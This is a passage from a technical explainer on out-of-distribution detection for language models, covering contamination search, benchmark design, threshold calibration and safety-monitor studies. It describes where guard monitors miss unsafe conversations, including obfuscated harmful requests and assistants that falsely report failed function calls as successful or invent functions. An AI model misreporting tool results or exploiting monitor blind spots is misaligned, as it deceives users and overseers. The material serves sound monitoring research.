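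This kind of search could find other wordings of "asked king to send him", which would correct some of the misleading zeros. But it can also match phrases that differ in an important way. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of 0.62, on a scale where identical phrases score 1. Years also occur in similar contexts, so a search for "14 March 2031" would probably return the same date in 2021 or 2019, even though the year is the one difference that makes the page underdetermined.

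Comparing whole passages has the same difficulty. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a search of the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series. The method represents each benchmark item and each training text as a vector, retrieves the training texts closest to each item, and has a language model judge whether they are duplicates. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the search found many exact duplicates and a few reworded ones, but most of the other close matches were much simpler puzzles of the same type.

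Simple puzzles in the training data may be enough to determine the answer to a hard one, but you can't tell that from a similarity score. For the 2031 page, the closest texts would probably be stories about bus fares from earlier years, and the continuing-world predictor and the fiction predictor continue those in exactly the same way.

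## What the tests measure and how a score performs in use

To test these methods, researchers need prompts whose correct labels they already know. Deciding whether the training text settles the continuation would be very hard to do for thousands of real prompts, so benchmarks normally label each text with the name of its source dataset instead.

### Labels taken from dataset names

A typical benchmark takes four steps:

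1. Choose a dataset and declare it in-distribution.
2. Declare a second dataset OOD, or hold back some categories of the first and declare those OOD.
3. Fit the detector to part of the in-distribution data.
4. Score new texts from both sides and report how well the scores separate them.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) built nine such pairs and tested RoBERTa on them in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) ran similar tests on the first LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* The table shows some of their results for Mahalanobis distance without fine-tuning. The last column is the share of OOD texts that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of in-distribution texts.

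| Model | In-distribution | OOD | AUROC | OOD texts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Newsgroup posts | RTE sentence pairs | 1.000 | 0% |
| RoBERTa | Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 0.990 | 1.2% |
| LLaMA 65B | Newsgroup posts | Other datasets | 1.000 | 0% |
| RoBERTa | News, some categories | News, the other categories | 0.550 | 93.9% |
| LLaMA 7B | Banking requests, half the types | The other half | 0.896 | 56.8% |
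| LLaMA 65B | Banking requests, half the types | The other half | 0.951 | 25.5% |

Scores in the first three rows were already almost perfect in 2023. But newsgroup posts differ from sentence pairs in length, layout and subject, so a very crude score might separate them too. The same RoBERTa detector did little better than guessing on news from other categories, with an AUROC of 0.550. Fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify the reference categories raised this to 0.877, but ordinary fine-tuning on the newsgroup task lowered the AUROC on RTE from 1.000 to 0.945. Uppaal and colleagues explain that the pretrained model groups texts by domain and fine-tuning splits each group by category.

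In the benchmark, "in-distribution" refers to the chosen dataset, not to RoBERTa's pretraining text. RoBERTa may have learned a great deal about film reviews in pretraining, but a detector still scores higher for flagging them as out-of-distribution. The label doesn't show whether the training text determined the model's prediction or whether the prediction was wrong.

*SCOPE* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model reworded 500 requests from bank customers without changing what the customers wanted. Mahalanobis distance flagged all 500, although the same procedure flagged only about 5% of familiar text in a control test. An assistant that handled the original requests could presumably handle the new wordings, so these flags were probably false alarms. The opposite mistake, treating an unfamiliar prompt as familiar, is harder to notice because a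 benchmark would count even the line about the pewter jug as familiar if it came from the in-distribution dataset.

### Obfuscated and ambiguous prompts

*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) addresses prompts that are hard to judge from their text alone. A question about killing a child may be a threat or may be about a child process in an operating system, and an attacker may surround a harmful request with junk characters. The detector therefore scores the model's response along with the prompt.

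1. Describe the unwanted kind of prompt in a few words, such as "impossible to answer".
2. Have a Llama 3 model write 200 prompts that fit the description and 200 that don't, and generate a response to each.
3. Convert every prompt and response into vectors, and join each pair into one longer vector.
4. Fit one Gaussian to the pairs that fit the description and another to the rest.
5. Score a new pair by the difference between its log-likelihoods under the two Gaussians.

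The detector had an AUROC of 0.991 on questions that need outside tools, such as today's weather in Berlin, and 0.979 on obfuscated harmful requests. Tint suggests that the response helps with the obfuscated requests because it doesn't contain their junk characters. The detector may also be recognising refusals, which tend to resemble one another.

The improvement over earlier methods is uncertain because some of the figures for those methods conflict. The table lists a 7.8% false-positive rate at 95% detection for COOD, one of the earlier methods, on the harmful requests. That rate implies an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922 = 0.876, but the table lists 0.821. The figures for cosine distance conflict in the same way on both sets.

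These tests label a prompt "OOD" if it is harmful or unanswerable, but an unanswerable prompt may still be within the training support. For example, a corpus may well determine how likely rain is in Berlin, just as it determines which surnames might end an unsigned letter. Reading the response also wouldn't help detect that a prompt written as a page from 2031 is outside the support. If the model continues the page with an ordinary story about bus fares, the story doesn't show that another predictor would have continued differently.

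### Setting the threshold

AUROC summarises a score's performance across all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. Li, Wang and colleagues use split conformal calibration, the usual way to choose a threshold with a guarantee.

1. Fix the detector completely.
2. Score 999 familiar prompts that played no part in building it.
3. Sort the scores and take the 950th lowest as the threshold.
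4. Flag any new prompt that scores higher.

If a new prompt comes from the same source as the 999 calibration prompts, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 50, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any scoring method. A detector that scored prompts at random would have the same false alarm rate, and it would miss 95% of unfamiliar prompts. Calibration on familiar data can't limit these misses because it doesn't use any information about how unfamiliar prompts score.

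The 5% is also an average over all familiar prompts. If 1% of an operator's ordinary traffic is in Latin, the detector could flag every Latin prompt and about 4% of the others without breaking the guarantee. If the traffic changes after calibration, the guarantee no longer applies.

A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still catch no OOD texts at its chosen threshold. With newsgroup posts as the in-distribution data and MNLI sentence pairs as the OOD data, Li, Wang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for Mahalanobis distance, yet the calibrated detector caught none of the MNLI pairs. This can happen when some in-distribution texts have very high scores. Suppose that 84% of in-distribution texts score below every OOD text and 16% score above every one. The AUROC is then 0.84, but a threshold at the 95th percentile of in-distribution scores is above all the OOD scores. In the same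 test, a logistic regression had a lower AUROC, 0.75, but caught 40% of the MNLI pairs.

Uppaal and colleagues had separated the same two datasets perfectly using Mahalanobis distance with RoBERTa. How well Mahalanobis distance works evidently depends on the model, layer and procedure.

### Several scores on the same prompts

The SCOPE experiments also compare several scores on Llama 2 7B. The table shows AUROCs for four in-distribution datasets. The trained gate is a logistic regression on the hidden state from a middle or late layer, fitted to examples of in-distribution and OOD text.

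| Score | SST-2 film reviews | CLINC150 banking | CLINC150 travel | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.999 | 0.799 | 0.861 | 0.671 |
| Cosine distance | 0.996 | 0.534 | 0.636 | 0.418 |
| Highest output probability | 0.636 | 0.890 | 0.912 | 0.468 |
| Trained gate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

Distance scores did much better than output probability on film reviews but worse on the two CLINC150 sets, where the OOD requests are closer to the familiar ones. The ranking also differs between studies. On CLINC150 banking requests, Liu, Zhan and colleagues had found an AUROC of 0.891 for cosine distance with LLaMA 7B and 0.720 for output probability.

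The gate does better partly because its training included OOD examples, and this advantage may not last when the examples change. In a later SCOPE test on a fixed split of the Banking77 requests, the same kind of regression had an AUROC of 0.45 and caught 4% of the OOD requests, while Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.70.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, compare more families of score. They started with a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates whether the assistant's behaviour is unsafe. They trained it on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of bad behaviour, then tested it on those seven. They then added OOD scores to the guard, weighting them as heavily as possible without losing detections on familiar unsafe conversations.

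Each threshold in the table flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The last column shows the results for 500 safe conversations of the same kind after machine translation into Swahili. The guard is a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest score of five guards | 37.1% | 0.0% |
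| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard and a model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |

The ensemble added nothing, because its members' scores were highly correlated. Of the single scores, Mahalanobis distance helped most, but it also flagged nearly all the Swahili conversations. After Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to its reference data, it flagged only 7.6% of the Swahili conversations and caught as many unsafe conversations as before. This fix takes little data, but an operator first has to discover each group that needs it.

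The catch rates measure a mixture of two abilities, since a conversation can be unsafe without being unfamiliar.

### When unfamiliar prompts are rare

Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts, but an operator's traffic may contain very few prompts outside the training support. Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are outside it. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 950 prompts correctly and 49,950 incorrectly. Only about 1.9% of the flagged prompts will be outside the training support.

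The table gives the share of flags that are real for other cases, always with 95% of the unfamiliar prompts caught.

| Unfamiliar prompts | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it compares one OOD text with one in-distribution text, regardless of how common each kind is. The columns are optimistic because a stricter threshold normally also catches fewer unfamiliar prompts. False alarms from a single overlooked group can also outnumber the real cases. If 1% of a million prompts were in Swahili, a detector that flagged 98.4% of the Swahili prompts would raise 9,840 false alarms, about ten times the number of prompts it was meant to find.

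Whether it is acceptable for only 1.9% of flags to be correct depends on what the service does with flagged prompts. Refusing 50,000 reasonable requests to stop 950 would be unacceptable for most services, but running a slower second check on 5% of the traffic may be practical. If the second check also catches 95% with 5% false alarms, and its errors are independent of the first's, about 3,400 flags remain and 27% of them are correct. The errors are probably not independent if both checks respond to unusual style.

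Another option is to test the traffic as a whole. Li, Wang and colleagues keep a running product that rises with each flagged prompt and falls with each accepted one. If 5% of familiar prompts are flagged and 50% of OOD prompts are assumed to be, each flag multiplies the product by 10 and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.53. The chance that the product ever reaches 100 on familiar traffic is at most 1%.

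This works well when a whole stream changes, for example if another company's customers start reaching a shop's assistant. It can't find rare unfamiliar prompts in ordinary traffic. In the example, the unfamiliar prompts raise the overall flag rate from 5% to 5.09%. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the method puts the baseline at 5.1% to allow for sampling error, so it would treat the stream as familiar.

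### Deciding which outputs to show

Some operators care more about whether the output is good than whether the input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, the 2022 study of a summariser and a translator, tested scores for selective generation, in which the system shows an output if it expects the quality to be high and otherwise abstains.

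Three paid raters scored each of 400 summaries from 1 to 5, with 100 from each of four collections. The average scores were about 3.5 for BBC articles (the in-distribution data), 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for dialogues. The relative distance between hidden states had separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles almost perfectly, yet the raters saw only a small drop in quality. A system that abstained on every out-of-distribution input would have withheld many decent summaries.

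Ren, Luo and colleagues combined perplexity with the distance by adding their percentile ranks. An output at the 90th percentile for perplexity and the 40th for distance scores 130, and the system abstains on the highest totals first. They also fitted a linear regression to an automatic measure of quality. The table shows how well each score predicted the human ratings, measured by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that the score and the ratings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

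| Score | BBC only | All four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, outputs | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.422 |

They then removed a growing share of the outputs, worst scores first, and measured the average quality of the rest. The combined scores gave the highest quality at almost every abstention rate, for both summaries and translations. Among the single scores, distance did better than perplexity at almost every rate for summaries. For translations, judged by an automatic measure, perplexity did better up to an abstention rate of about 65%, and distance did better above that.

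The system dropped texts in a sensible order. It rejected Reddit stories and dialogues first, and kept nearly all the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail summaries until it had abstained on 30% of the total. In translation, legal sentences were among the last it dropped, and their translations had the highest quality of any collection, 0.781 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for held-out sentences from the translator's own domain. The OOD benchmark had counted the low distances of legal text as a failure, but here the system kept the best translations because of them.

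But these gains depend on the mixture of collections. Three quarters of the rated summaries came from OOD collections, and distance helps mainly by distinguishing between collections. Among BBC articles alone, distance predicted almost nothing, and adding it to perplexity didn't help. In traffic with one unfamiliar document in a thousand, the combined score would probably do about as well as perplexity alone. Even a τ of 0.422 means that, leaving ties aside, the score ranks only about 71% of pairs correctly.

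Quality also differs from training support, since a good story about bus fares in 2031 would get a high rating whichever predictor wrote it.

### A test with two known rules

An experimenter who writes the training text can know which prompts it leaves open. Suppose a program generates short pages, each with the layout of news or of a novel and a date before or after 2024, but never generates news with a late date. The rules of the continuing-world predictor (follow the layout) and the fiction predictor (follow the date) then fit the corpus equally well, as they did before. A test could then run as follows:

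1. Compute the log-likelihood of the corpus under each rule and confirm that the two are equal.
2. Train a model from scratch, because a pretrained model might already favour one rule.
3. Set the threshold so that 1% of new pages from the same program raise a false alarm.
4. Score the four groups of prompts in the table.
5. Add 1,000 pages of late-dated news that continue as news, train again, and rescore the same late-dated prompts.

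| Prompts | Kind present in the corpus? | Do the rules agree? | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News dated after 2024 | No | No | Flag |
| News about chess, a topic the program used only in novels | No | Yes | Accept |
| Novels set after 2024 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| News that stops just before a randomly chosen price | Yes | Yes | Accept |

The chess prompts matter most, because a detector that flags them as often as it flags the late-dated news is responding to missing combinations in general, as a distance score might. A rule that treats chess news as fiction would also fit the corpus, but it needs a special exception, like the predictor that fails only on "347 + 586 =". The price prompts reveal detectors that mistake having several possible continuations for having a continuation the training text doesn't determine. In step 5 the training text changes while the prompts stay identical,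 so a score that doesn't fall can't be measuring what the training text determines.

Passing the test would show only that a detector can recognise one disagreement in a small artificial corpus. Real corpora are harder, so failing would be more informative.

Existing experiments contain parts of such a test. Reizinger and colleagues used rule-breaking prompts with the a-then-b language. These prompts already have the right label, and a detector could score them alongside ordinary prompts.

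Some of the unsafe conversations collected by Feng and colleagues come close to a case that the guard's training data leaves undecided, though Feng and colleagues don't describe them this way. In that training data, function calls (requests that the assistant sends to other software) always succeed, and the conversations are labeled "safe". These labels fit both the rule that conversations with function calls are safe and the rule that they are safe only when the assistant reports the result truthfully. The two rules give different labels when a call fails and the assistant claims that it worked. One test collection contains such conversations, and others in which the assistant pretends that a missing function exists.

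The guard flagged 0.6% of this collection, although its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Adding perplexity lowered the figure to 0.1%. Feng and colleagues explain that only a few tokens in these conversations are unusual, so averaging hides them, as it hid the date on the page from 2031. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised the share flagged to 2.7%, the best result of any method they tried.

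The five-guard ensemble flagged 0.3%. It uses the highest of its members' scores, so a single member that had firmly learned the second rule could have triggered a flag, but apparently none had. All five started from the same pretrained model, and a similar shared history made the branched models in the earlier ensemble experiments agree.
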